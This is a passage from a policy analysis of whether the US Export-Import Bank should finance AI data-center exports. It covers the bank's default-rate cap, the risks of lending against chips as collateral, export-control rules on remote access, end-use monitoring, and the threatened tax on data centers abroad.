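|---|---|
| One installment | $8.6 billion |
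| Two installments | $3.8 billion |
| Five installments | $1.4 billion |
| The whole loan | $700 million |

The last figure is slightly more than $686 million because the new loan also adds to the total financing.

A $340 million loan could therefore fail completely without triggering the cap, because it would raise the default rate only to 1.45 percent. A second identical failure would raise the rate to 1.97 percent, and a third would take it well past 2 percent. A default on the $66 million guarantee for the Ivorian data center would, by itself, raise the rate only to 1.03 percent.

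EXIM had a little less room by September 2025, when the rate was 1.02 percent. It can lower the rate by renegotiating a loan so that the borrower will repay the missed amounts later, because those payments then no longer count as overdue. New lending also lowers the rate, at least at first, because it increases total financing before any payments are due.

Under the U.S. Code, if the rate is 2 percent or more for a quarter, EXIM may not exceed the amount it had outstanding on the last day of that quarter until the rate falls below 2 percent. Read literally, this would let the bank replace old loans as borrowers repaid them but not grow, which is a bit more lenient than the ban on new lending that accounts of the cap usually describe. The cap would still be a serious problem for a new program such as ExportAI, because exporters using it would have to compete with all of the bank's other exporters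 for the little room that repayments opened up.

### The case for a bolder bank

In an April commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Akhter recommends abolishing EXIM's default cap. She says EXIM is the only major export credit agency that must stop new lending when its default rate reaches a fixed level. She argues that the rule treats a late payment like a permanent loss and does not account for a loan's strategic value. Japan's and Australia's agencies manage risk through careful lending, pricing and diversification, and the DFC has no such cap either.

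Ahn and Hiltibran want Congress to remove or relax the cap on EXIM's default rate. Their options include raising the threshold to 4 percent, counting only defaults that cause EXIM a loss, and excluding deals under the China and Transformational Exports Program, which covers AI. They also note that a quarterly test gives borrowers little time to catch up on payments.

The cap on EXIM's default rate could discourage lending even if the bank never reaches it. In *Review of EXIM’s Default Rate Management Practices* (2022), the bank's inspector general reported that several officials blamed the cap for a culture of risk aversion. One senior official said the default rate effectively managed the agency. Officials also described a vicious circle in which the bank avoids risky deals, its portfolio shrinks, and each remaining default then counts for more in the rate. They said deals in new technologies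 suffered most.

The inspector general agreed that the default rate had contributed to slow progress in the China program. But staff who worked on loans day to day said it didn't affect their work, and that they simply applied the charter's test of a reasonable assurance of repayment. The senior officials had a reason to blame the cap, because the bank was asking Congress for relief from it at the time.

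EXIM uses only a quarter of its lending authority, and the 2015–2019 shutdown explains much of the gap better than the cap does. Ahn and Hiltibran go too far when they call the cap a key factor. Congress added the lending freeze in December 2015, so it overlapped with the shutdown and their effects are hard to separate. The cap also didn't stop EXIM from approving the $10 billion Project Vault loan, the largest in its history.

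Akhter also proposes giving EXIM a "national interest window" and a modest reserve to absorb losses. The window would be similar to Export Finance Australia's national interest account, which is for deals that the government wants for strategic reasons. The Australian government bears the losses on that account, and ordinary deals go through a separate commercial account.

### The case for keeping the limits

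The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, points out that taxpayers could be responsible for losses from EXIM's operations, including losses from fraud (GAO, 2026). Critics of the bank cite this risk as a reason to close it. For those who would keep the bank open but hold it to its present limits, the default-rate cap has the practical advantage of working even when everyone involved wants to lend. An official who approves a ten-year loan can announce the sale immediately, while a default may come long after they have left. Almost any AI export can also be called strategic, so a bank that judges loans by their strategic value may find it hard to refuse one.

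The 2 percent cap on EXIM's default rate has also proved less restrictive than it sounds. The rate peaked at 1.56 percent in June 2021, after the pandemic had grounded many of the airlines that owed the bank money. Since defaults stayed below the cap even then, it probably leaves room for some AI loans to fail.

The default-rate formula is also lenient, because it drops unpaid debts once a deal reaches its original final repayment date, whether or not EXIM has recovered the money. The bank gave this as the main reason its default rate fell in early 2025.

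In 2022 the inspector general asked for a measure that private lenders commonly use, the outstanding balance of all loans with late payments as a share of total exposure. For payments at least 30 days late, it was 2.13 percent, compared with an official default rate of 0.95 percent. More than half of the 66 late transactions were at least 1,000 days overdue. EXIM replied that some foreign borrowers routinely pay late but eventually pay. That is a fair objection to the 30-day measure, but it hardly applies to debts 1,000 days or more overdue.

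The review also found weak record-keeping. EXIM first put the figure at 1.79 percent, then 1.96 percent and finally 2.13 percent, after the inspector general noticed that some troubled loans were missing. EXIM accepted the recommendation to centralize its data. EXIM OIG's *Considerations for EXIM Reauthorization* (July 2026) described the balance between managing risk and staying competitive as an ongoing challenge.

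Default rates also vary widely across the bank's portfolio. In March 2025 the rate was 0.4 percent for aircraft, which made up more than half of total financing, and 1.55 percent for everything else. It was above 2 percent for deals in sub-Saharan Africa and for those involving small businesses. If EXIM moved from financing airliners for rich airlines to financing servers for poorer countries, it would probably add more exports, but its default rate would rise even if the new loans did no worse than its existing loans to similar borrowers.

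That is a good reason to change the rule, but not to abandon it. Akhter's separate account seems the best of the proposals, if Congress limits its size and pays for the expected losses in advance. If strategic AI loans needed 10 cents of reserves per dollar beyond what EXIM can charge in fees, Congress would have to provide $200 million to support $2 billion of lending, and it could decide whether the exports were worth the money. Excluding these loans from the default rate would also free EXIM to make them, but it would make the risk harder to see.

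### Chips as security for a loan

EXIM has little experience with AI loans going wrong, and its default report gives no separate figure for them. The main risk depends on how the buyer expects to repay. A health ministry repays from its budget, so the value of its servers matters much less than the government's finances, especially if the finance ministry guarantees the loan. A company that builds a data center and rents out the computing power has to repay from that income. If the income falls short, EXIM may have to rely on what it can recover from the equipment.

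Equipment is useful security only if it is worth more than the debt. Suppose a company borrows $340 million to buy $400 million of equipment, most of it chips. The table compares the debt with the equipment's value under two guesses about how fast that value falls. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Years after repayment starts | Debt on a 5-year loan | Debt on a 10-year loan | Equipment losing 20% a year | Equipment losing 35% a year |
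|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 306 | 320 | 260 |
| 2 | 204 | 272 | 256 | 169 |
| 3 | 136 | 238 | 205 | 110 |
| 4 | 68 | 204 | 164 | 71 |
| 5 | 0 | 170 | 131 | 46 |

If the equipment loses 20 percent of its value a year, it is always worth enough to cover the balance on the five-year loan, but starting in the second year it is worth less than the balance on the ten-year loan. At 35 percent a year, it doesn't cover even the five-year loan for the first three years. The largest shortfall at that rate is $35 million on the five-year loan and about $133 million on the ten-year loan.

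EXIM would probably recover less than these values. It would have to find a buyer, perhaps obtain an export license to move the chips, and pay to remove and test them. Some of the original price covers installation, which is worth nothing to the next owner. The building and its power connection may keep their value better, but only if someone else wants to run a data center there.

The company's income could also fall quickly. A five-year loan of $340 million at 5 percent interest would require payments of about $84 million in the first year. If the company earns $150 million from renting out computing power and spends $50 million on electricity, staff and other costs, it has $100 million left and can pay. If rental prices fall by 20 percent, it has only $70 million left and cannot pay in full. A drop of about 11 percent would leave it with just enough to pay.

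These two risks tend to occur together. When a much better chip comes out, customers pay less to use the old ones, and the old ones resell for less. So the collateral is likely to be worth least when EXIM needs it. A fall in demand for computing would also hurt many AI borrowers at once. Three loans of $340 million could all default for the same reason even if the borrowers were in three different countries, and those defaults would be enough to trigger the default-rate cap.

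The shortage of advanced chips currently helps lenders by supporting rental prices and resale values. But a five-year loan that starts in 2027 runs until 2032, and supply could catch up with demand long before then.

EXIM can reduce its risk by lending for shorter periods, asking for more than 15 percent in cash, or requiring the data center to sign up customers before it draws the loan. A contract that obliges a customer to pay for five years, whether or not it uses the computing power, protects EXIM from a fall in prices as long as the customer stays solvent. Each of these conditions makes the loan less attractive to the buyer, and a competing lender may not insist on them. They still seem reasonable for private data centers, because EXIM's job is to finance exports, and a loan that is safe only if computing prices stay high for a decade is a bet on the AI market.

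### What auditors found in EXIM's credit checks

The Government Accountability Office's *Expanded Use of Delinquent Federal Debt Data Could Better Mitigate Credit Risk* (September 2026) reviewed how EXIM approves loan guarantees. It found that the bank had followed its underwriting guidelines but didn't check thoroughly enough for applicants with overdue debts to the federal government.

People who owe certain overdue federal debts generally can't receive federal loans or guarantees. Before the board votes on a deal, EXIM's policy requires a check of a government database for debts other than taxes, such as student loans, but it doesn't require this check for deals that staff approve on their own. Since April 2023 the bank has also screened everyone involved in a guarantee through a private company's database, but that database covers only some federal tax debts. Two government systems offer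 better information for free, and the auditors made one recommendation to address the gap.

This weakness is easy to fix, and for ExportAI it matters most for smaller guarantees, which staff can approve without the board. The review gives some assurance that EXIM follows its own procedures, but it doesn't test whether EXIM can use them to judge a chip's future value or a data center's income. A foreign cloud company with no debts to the US government could pass every check the auditors recommend and still go bankrupt when computing prices fall.

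### The bills before Congress

With renewal still undecided on December 1, as Fitzgerald reported, the main proposals differ in how much else they would change:

| Proposal | Main changes |
|---|---|
| S. 3772 | Extends the bank and its China program by ten years, the longest renewal in EXIM's history, and keeps the $135 billion cap |
| House discussion draft, March 2026 | Extends both by five years, keeps the $135 billion cap and adds nuclear energy to the China program |
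| S. 4781 | Raises the exposure cap to $205 billion and adds domestic production to the bank's mission |
| S. 5254 | Raises the default-rate cap to 4 percent and excludes up to $50 billion of the China program's support from the calculation |

The Congressional Research Service also lists H.R. 1615 and its Senate companion, S. 753, among several bills that would ease the default calculation, change the China program, or both.

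S. 5254 would make the biggest difference to AI lending. On the March 2025 figures, a 4 percent cap would mean that a single failed loan would trigger a freeze at about $2 billion instead of $700 million. The exclusion goes much further because AI falls under the China program, so an excluded AI loan of any size could fail without affecting the default rate. The $50 billion limit on the exclusion is also larger than everything EXIM had outstanding in September 2025. If Congress adopts the exclusion, it should at least require EXIM to publish a separate default rate for the excluded loans.

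Renewing EXIM's charter for ten years would reassure a foreign government that is planning a data center over several years, while a five-year charter would require EXIM to seek renewal from Congress sooner, when the first ExportAI loans would have some repayment history.

### What a lapse would do to ExportAI

If the charter expires, EXIM generally can't approve new transactions, but it can still manage existing loans and honor guarantees while it winds down. The law also protects commitments that EXIM makes before the deadline, even if they last for years afterwards, so exporters with nearly finished applications have a reason to hurry.

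ExportAI could therefore stop before it makes its first known loan. The 33 packages that Commerce designated in November would keep their designation, because Commerce runs that program separately. Officials could still promote them abroad, but the packages would lose access to EXIM's financing, and a letter of interest from the bank would be little use to a buyer. Companies whose customers needed credit would have to find it elsewhere or lend the money themselves.

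A short lapse would do less damage than a permanent closure, though buyers might remember it. The bank's inspector general concluded that the 2015 lapse and the board's long period without a quorum had hurt EXIM's reputation and its ability to find new business. Congress has sometimes extended the charter through spending laws. An extension of a few months would keep ExportAI open, but a government negotiating a five-year loan still wouldn't know whether EXIM would be able to approve it.

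Congress also has to extend the China and Transformational Exports Program, which expires on the same day. If it renewed only the bank, EXIM could still finance AI exports under its general powers, but those exports would lose their share of the $27 billion reserve and their exemption from having to show Chinese competition.

Even a full renewal might not keep EXIM approving large loans. Its board had only three members in August, the minimum for a quorum, and the term of one of them, Spencer Bachus, expires on January 20, 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. If he leaves and the Senate hasn't confirmed anyone new, the board won't be able to approve a data center loan. Since 2019, the law has provided for a temporary board after 120 days without a quorum, made up of the remaining members, the secretaries of commerce and the Treasury, and the US trade representative. That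 board can approve loans but can't change the bank's policies, so it couldn't revise ExportAI's terms if the first deals went badly.

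## Security objections and export controls

Critics of subsidized AI exports worry that a buyer will let a Chinese company use the chips, or will use them to spy on its own citizens. Either could do harm even if EXIM recovers its loan in full.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. It aims to limit Chinese companies' ability to build leading AI models for military and civilian use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company may still get the chips through a middleman in another country, or rent their computing power over the internet from a data center there.

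Subsidies could add to this risk by letting more buyers own advanced chips, including buyers in countries with few officials to police them. The financing also puts the owners in debt, and an owner with idle chips and an installment due would be tempted to take a Chinese customer.

The buyer's own government may also pose a risk. Like the centers in Huawei's Egyptian bid, an American center could end up serving its army and surveillance agencies.

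### The case for selling anyway

Supporters reply that these governments will buy AI systems from someone. If Nvidia supplies the chips, the US can require the owner to screen its customers and admit inspectors, and can refuse to sell it more chips if it doesn't. The US could impose no such requirements on a buyer of Huawei chips, and a Chinese company would probably maintain the machines. BIS (2026) similarly promises to promote American technology worldwide "for legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting the sensitive parts.

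This argument works well for small government data centers, which Huawei could supply. But Huawei is short of chips, so the alternative to a very large American data center may be a smaller one or none at all. The argument also assumes that someone enforces the American conditions after the chips arrive.

### The license comes before the money

An exporter can't legally ship a controlled chip without a license, whoever is paying. Under an EXIM guarantee, the lender pays the exporter after receiving shipping documents, so in practice the exporter needs the license before it can be paid. EXIM could presumably approve a loan while BIS is still reviewing the license application, but if the review took a long time, the buyer would owe the commitment fee on money it couldn't yet use.

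BIS examines who will use the chips, while EXIM examines whether the buyer will repay. A rich cloud company with many Chinese customers might satisfy EXIM but not BIS, while a struggling hospital might satisfy only BIS.

Designation doesn't replace either decision, though it can get a license application reviewed sooner. The security layer in every full-stack package mainly protects the system from intruders, so it does little to stop an owner from renting chips to a forbidden customer.

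### The rules before November 2026

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of some closed AI models, with countries sorted into tiers. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes it as a system in which buyers and countries willing to accept security conditions would get the best American technology.

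Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the framework. That month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would write a replacement. For the next 18 months, exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that exporters still needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, a requirement dating from November 2023.

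Meanwhile, the administration had made some chip sales to China itself easier. Before January 2026, BIS normally refused to license them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The seller must show that the exports won't delay American orders, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

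The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in most other countries. So a Chinese company could get a case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, while BIS would normally refuse the same chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia. The rule weakens the security objection somewhat for older chips, because China may be able to buy some of them directly. The objection is stronger for newer chips and for large quantities of any chip.

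### What the November rule requires

None of these rules stopped foreign data centers from renting out their chips to Chinese companies. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing remote computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS released an interim final rule on November 16, 2026 that closes much of this gap. It took effect three days later, with public comments open until January 19, 2027. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

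The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s.

The new restriction on AI chip sales also applies to data centers outside embargoed countries, so a data center in Poland needs to watch its customers as carefully as one in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction more narrowly, as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

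Some other provisions matter for buyers who plan to own their chips for years:

- The limit covers a single data center or a group of linked ones that work as a unit.
- An owner that bought its chips for permitted uses needs a license if it later starts serving these companies above the limit. This applies even if it bought the chips second-hand.
- Data centers that were already serving them above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.
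- Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, as Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports.

The rule separately adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a license regardless of the customer. BIS cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement, subject to monthly reports. BIS also restored older license requirements for groups of countries that include Egypt, and formally scrapped most of the diffusion framework.

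The table applies the rules to some hypothetical sales of advanced chips.

| Buyer | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Polish cloud company with no Chinese customers | No |
| Polish cloud company that plans to rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company | Yes |
| Polish subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, and BIS will normally refuse it |
| Indonesian hospital group | Yes |
| American cloud company in Indonesia with no Chinese customers | No, but someone must file monthly reports |

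The last two rows are awkward for ExportAI because EXIM mostly lends to foreign buyers, who now need a license in these five countries that an American cloud company doesn't. In Malaysia, where the government was leaning towards Huawei, an American seller has to wait for a BIS license and Huawei doesn't. Priority review for designated packages therefore matters more than it did before November.

Changes to export rules also create a credit risk. A company halfway through building a data center could lose access to the rest of its chips, or to customers whose payments it needed to repay EXIM. The November rule protects some shipments already on their way, but only for 30 days and under certain conditions.

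The rule still leaves gaps. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten separate data centers without any of them exceeding the limit. These chips would be poorly suited to training one very large model, which needs chips that work closely together, but they would be fine for running finished models or many smaller experiments. The license requirement also depends on what the exporter knows, so a customer that hides its Chinese owners may avoid it.

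### What the Huang case had to do with it

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

Megaspeed calls its business "legitimate and lawful," according to The National's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left last year as it launches internal investigation* (2026). PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reported that the company says Huang left in 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. The US has put Megaspeed and its affiliates on a trade blacklist, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026).

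Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 23, after 11 days. Its board said that, based on input from senior US officials, it was confident his return posed no national security risk. President Trump said the government had no reason to think otherwise, according to *Trump Applauds NVIDIA's Decision to Reinstate Jensen Huang* (Lee, 2026).

Work on the November rule must have begun before the scandal, although *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were already finishing it, and four days is too little time to draft 132 pages of export regulation. The scandal probably affected the timing, and perhaps who was in charge, since BIS took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury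 Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

The allegations matter for ExportAI because Megaspeed, a regional cloud company building data centers across Southeast Asia, looked like a plausible borrower. A credit check would have shown whether it could pay for the chips, but not where they were going. If Megaspeed did send chips to China without a license, it broke existing rules. A new license requirement can't prevent such violations unless someone checks where the chips are.

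### Who checks after delivery

The November rule puts much of this work on companies. Data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers," including who owns them directly or indirectly. BIS can investigate and punish violations. It has also warned countries that tolerate evasion to expect import restrictions or tighter licensing. But data center operators earn money from their customers, so they have little reason to look hard for hidden owners.

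EXIM might be well placed to help, because it deals with the borrower for years and already has a system for checking how buyers use certain exports. Congress bans the bank from financing defense goods, but since 1994 it has allowed an exception for "dual-use" goods that are nonlethal and mainly for civilian purposes. In 2011, for example, EXIM lent a French company about $64 million for a satellite intended mainly for television and broadband.

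The buyer of a dual-use export must send reports, which usually include an annual certificate describing the export's civilian and military uses. An EXIM engineer follows up on late reports and decides within the first 120 days of each year whether the buyer complied in the previous year. If something looks wrong, the engineer refers the case to senior managers and the bank's lawyers.

In August 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in GAO-26-109201 that EXIM was monitoring no dual-use exports because buyers had repaid the loans in full. The board last approved a new dual-use loan in fiscal 2012. GAO had also reported in 2025 that EXIM was monitoring no dual-use exports.

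That means EXIM has little recent practice at monitoring, though it isn't evidence of neglect, since there was nothing left to monitor. The bank's earlier record was mixed. In 2014 the auditors found that officials often failed to pursue missing documents promptly, according to Defense Daily. EXIM tightened its guidance the next year, but a 2017 review found that staff had sometimes judged a buyer compliant before receiving its end-use documents.

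EXIM's monitoring stops when the buyer repays its loan, so a data center owner could pay off the loan early and keep using the chips without further checks.

### Would the dual-use rules cover AI?

EXIM's dual-use rules would probably not apply to most AI deals. In export control, "dual-use" describes any product with both civilian and military uses, which includes advanced AI chips. EXIM uses the term more narrowly. It first decides whether an export is a defense article, based on the buyer, the product and the intended use. It considers the dual-use exception, with its monitoring requirements, only if the export is a defense article.

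An Nvidia server sold to a hospital or a cloud company is not a defense article under that test, so EXIM wouldn't have to monitor it. If a defense ministry bought the same server, EXIM would presume it was a defense article. The bank could finance it only with convincing evidence that the ministry would use the server mainly for civilian work, and would then have to monitor it.

A shared government data center is harder to classify. Suppose Egypt's communications ministry buys one and gives the army a fifth of the computing power. EXIM might treat the whole purchase as civilian because a civilian ministry is the buyer, or as dual-use because the army is a user. Treating it as dual-use seems safer, because otherwise a government could avoid monitoring by choosing which ministry signs the contract. A police surveillance system might fall outside the rules entirely, since GAO's summary of the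 policy refers to military buyers and products designed for military use.

EXIM's dual-use authority expires along with its charter, so Congress could settle these questions when it renews both. The simplest change would be to require end-use reports for any large AI data center that EXIM finances, whether or not it counts as a defense article.

### Conditions that would answer the objection

Reports from the buyer wouldn't be enough on their own, because a dishonest owner can sign a false certificate. The US has already used or proposed most of the pieces of a stronger system. For a large data center, BIS and EXIM could require the following:

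- **A list of customers and their ultimate owners.** The January 2026 rule already requires sellers to list remote users in China and seven other places, or with parent companies there.
- **Physical counts.** Inspectors would match the chips' serial numbers against the shipment on delivery, and again on unannounced visits.
- **Audits of actual use.** An independent auditor would compare the center's records with its customer list. The January rule's testing laboratories offer a model, since they must be American and have no financial interest in the deal, though they only test chips before export.
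- **A promise from the host government.** Under a 2024 program for pre-approved foreign data centers, operators could have to disclose their customers and safeguards, and the host country had to assure Washington that the technology would be secure, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).
- **Matching terms in the loan and the license.** A breach would let EXIM stop paying out the loan, and the license conditions would continue after the buyer had repaid it.

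Physical counts would be most useful against smuggling, and audits against forbidden rentals. A hospital with a few servers wouldn't need either, so the conditions could start at a size somewhat below the November limit.

EXIM shouldn't decide whether a borrower has violated export controls. If it demanded immediate repayment and the borrower couldn't pay, the unpaid debt would raise the bank's default rate, so the bank has a reason to overlook violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has no loan at stake. EXIM also has limited information. GAO found that the bank gathers information about possible fraud from its own loan officers but not from outside groups.

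Exporters would lose some sales under these conditions. Malaysia wants more control over its data, and its government may not want American auditors reading a data center's records. Huawei could offer it a system without audits. EXIM would then have to choose between financing a data center it couldn't check and losing the sale. For a large center full of the newest chips, losing the sale seems better.

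Inspections would be less effective against abuse by the buyer's own government. An auditor can count chips and identify the ministry using them, but may not be able to tell whether the ministry is predicting traffic or tracking dissidents, especially if the work is secret. Refusing the loan is a more reliable safeguard for police and intelligence systems in countries without independent courts, even though Huawei might then win the contract.

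## Whether the US should finance data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, four days after the Commerce Department named its first 33 AI export packages, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. Two weeks later, the Washington Sun reported that EXIM and another federal lender were considering support for data centers in El Salvador. The tax might not apply to projects that EXIM finances, because EXIM usually lends to foreign owners. But most of Trump's reasons for wanting data centers in the US apply regardless of who owns them.

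### The threatened tax

Trump threatened to tax US companies that build data centers overseas at a White House news conference after a trip to Asia. He first said he wouldn't allow companies to build data centers in other countries, then said they could if they paid the tax. He called it a "breaking story" that he hadn't yet told his own officials, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026).

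Trump's main reason for keeping data centers in the US was that, if they were allowed to go abroad, "China will take all of them" (Daly and Cooper, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, 2026). He also wants the most advanced AI to stay in American hands, and he promised lower taxes and cheaper electricity to towns with data centers (Rainey, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*, 2026). He said that letting chipmaking move abroad had been "very destructive to our country" (Stan, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, 2026).

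Trump gave no rate or start date for the threatened tax and didn't say which companies would pay it. His only example was a planned data center in Finland, whose owner he didn't name. Google had promised in September to invest €13 billion at four Finnish sites. In *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, Deutscher (2026) expects that defining AI data centers will be difficult if the tax covers only those. Cloud companies run AI and other work in the same buildings, some of which predate large language models.

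The president also can't impose a new tax alone. Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump didn't say whether he would ask Congress or try to use existing executive powers. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so a bill will need Democratic support unless it passes before the new members take their seats in January.

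The White House repeated Trump's remarks in its summary of the briefing, but none of its releases that day set out a policy, according to Stan. No order or bill appears to have followed by December 6.

Trump could ask federal lenders to turn down projects owned by American companies, or tell the Commerce Department to stop promoting them. Either would affect the export program sooner than a tax bill could.

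### The case for building at home

Supporters of building at home can reasonably ask why the federal government should take a risk on a data center in San Salvador rather than one in West Virginia. A data center in West Virginia employs American construction workers and can pay taxes to an American town. No foreign government can seize it, and US officials can inspect it without another country's permission.

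A sale abroad keeps some of these benefits. If an American factory builds the servers, its workers have the same jobs whether the servers go to Texas or El Salvador. The US mainly loses the construction work and local taxes when the data center is built abroad. The argument for building at home first is stronger against exports whose servers ship straight from Asia.

The tax is a poor way to address Trump's worry about China. Deutscher links Trump's remark to reports that Chinese companies train AI models in data centers in countries such as Malaysia. The November export rule already restricts this, and it treats American ownership as a safeguard by exempting American companies from some of the licenses that foreign buyers need. A tax on American owners would discourage the companies that Commerce trusts most and leave more of the market to foreign ones.

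Some data centers can't usefully move to the US. Developers build close to users to reduce delays in tasks such as payment processing, and sending large amounts of data over long distances is expensive, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). Some countries also require companies to process certain data locally. If a tax stopped Google from building in Finland, it might rent space from a Finnish company instead, which would keep the chips in Finland without bringing a data center to West Virginia.

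American voters may not want the extra data centers either. In 2026 they favored limits on development in 52 of 53 ballot measures, according to Bragg. Local opposition has blocked enough permits to become a bottleneck for the industry, ABC News reported in *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). Trump says communities should demand a share of the money, and he mentioned a place where residents each get $10,000. If such deals win people over, more projects could go ahead at home, but a tax on foreign sites does not reduce local opposition.

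### Americans first in line for chips

Another argument for putting domestic buyers first is that advanced chips are scarce. If an American startup is waiting for chips and EXIM helps a foreign ministry buy the same kind, the government may be making the startup wait longer.

The best-known proposal to prevent this is the GAIN AI Act of 2025, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia opposed the bill and said the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

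Commerce adopted part of the idea a month later, when it began requiring companies that sell certain chips to China to show that the sales won't delay American orders. Neither the bill nor the rule would give an American startup priority over a buyer in El Salvador or Turkey, because the US has no arms embargo on either country. Congress would need a much broader law to give American buyers priority in every sale that ExportAI might support.

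For small government projects, that seems excessive. Even if Nvidia supplied all the equipment for a $400 million data center, the sale would equal about a third of 1 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter. A few such sales would barely affect American buyers. Dozens of them, or one enormous center in the Gulf, could cause noticeable delays.

How much chip exports hurt American companies also depends on what those companies lack. A company that has a building and electricity but no chips loses out when the chips go abroad, while one still waiting for a local permit couldn't use them yet.

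### El Salvador and Turkey

The Washington Sun reported on December 4 that EXIM and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) are considering support for data centers in El Salvador, in a project led by Dell and Nvidia. It also reported that one of the two agencies is considering a project in Turkey.

Neither the agencies nor Dell and Nvidia appear to have publicly confirmed the projects. Knox (2026), in *Trump administration begins backtracking on no data centers abroad pledge*, describes the administration as "already moving to reverse" Trump's promise. That seems premature, because agencies consider many deals they never approve, and the administration hasn't withdrawn the tax threat.

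The El Salvador report is plausible, though. DFC's chief executive, Ben Black, met President Nayib Bukele around the start of August and praised the country's plans to attract technology investment. Black said DFC hoped to invest in infrastructure there but named no projects or amounts (Carranza, *CEO de financiera de EE. UU. se reúne con Bukele*, 2026). In December 2025, another DFC official said the agency wanted to invest in AI data centers and would focus on Latin America (Bloomberg Law, *US DFC Targets AI, Minerals in Expansion*, 2025).

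Both kinds of project also have precedents. EXIM's guarantee for Côte d'Ivoire supported a national data center that will be the hub of the government's digital systems, and in May EXIM (2026) gave the American company behind it, the Cybastion Institute of Technology, a "Deal of the Year" award. In September, ten weeks before the tax threat, the administration announced a $99.6 million loan to an American-owned mobile network to expand its digital infrastructure in Africa, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lends $100M to US-owned cell phone network in Africa* (2026).

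The most important open question about the El Salvador project is who would own the data centers. Dell and Nvidia could "lead" the project by supplying the equipment, by investing in the company that runs it, or both. The cost, the number of chips and each agency's share are also unclear.

### How DFC differs from EXIM

EXIM finances American exports, while DFC finances investment in other countries. EXIM could lend a Salvadoran ministry the money to buy American servers even if no American company had a stake in the data center. DFC could support an American company's data center in El Salvador even if the servers were Korean, as long as the project served development or US foreign policy.

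DFC can also buy shares in a company, which EXIM can't. A lender earns only the agreed interest, but a shareholder can profit if the data center does well and may lose its whole investment if it fails. DFC also insures investors against political risks, such as a government seizing their property.

Congress originally directed DFC to invest mainly in poorer countries, but the agency now also plans to invest in wealthy ones such as Canada and Australia. It has plenty of room to lend. Its new commitments fell by 70 percent even as Congress raised its credit limit, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress More Than Tripled the Credit Limit of an Agency* (2026).

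EXIM and DFC could support the same project. Suppose a Salvadoran data center costs $600 million, with $400 million going to American equipment and $200 million to land, buildings and power. EXIM could lend $340 million toward the equipment. If DFC lent another $160 million, the owners would need to raise only $100 million.

This would leave US taxpayers carrying the risk on five-sixths of the cost. If the data center failed, both loans would probably fail together, but only EXIM's would count toward the default rate that can restrict the bank's lending. The agencies should therefore look at their combined risk before either approves its part.

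DFC could also go ahead without EXIM if Congress lets the bank's charter expire on December 31. Dell and Nvidia would then have more reason to structure the project as an American investment, the kind most exposed to Trump's tax.

### Which projects a tax would reach

Trump threatened companies that "build" data centers abroad, which could mean those that own them or those that construct them for someone else. The table shows how much this difference matters.

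| Project | Tax on American owners | Tax on American builders |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry buys American servers and hires a local builder | No | No |
| A ministry hires an American company to build a center for it | No | Yes |
| An American cloud company builds its own center abroad | Yes | Yes |
| An American cloud company puts its servers in a local company's building | Perhaps | No |
| A ministry rents computing power from a center in Texas | No | No |

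Congress couldn't tax servers as they leave the country, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but it could tax an American company on a data center the company owns abroad.

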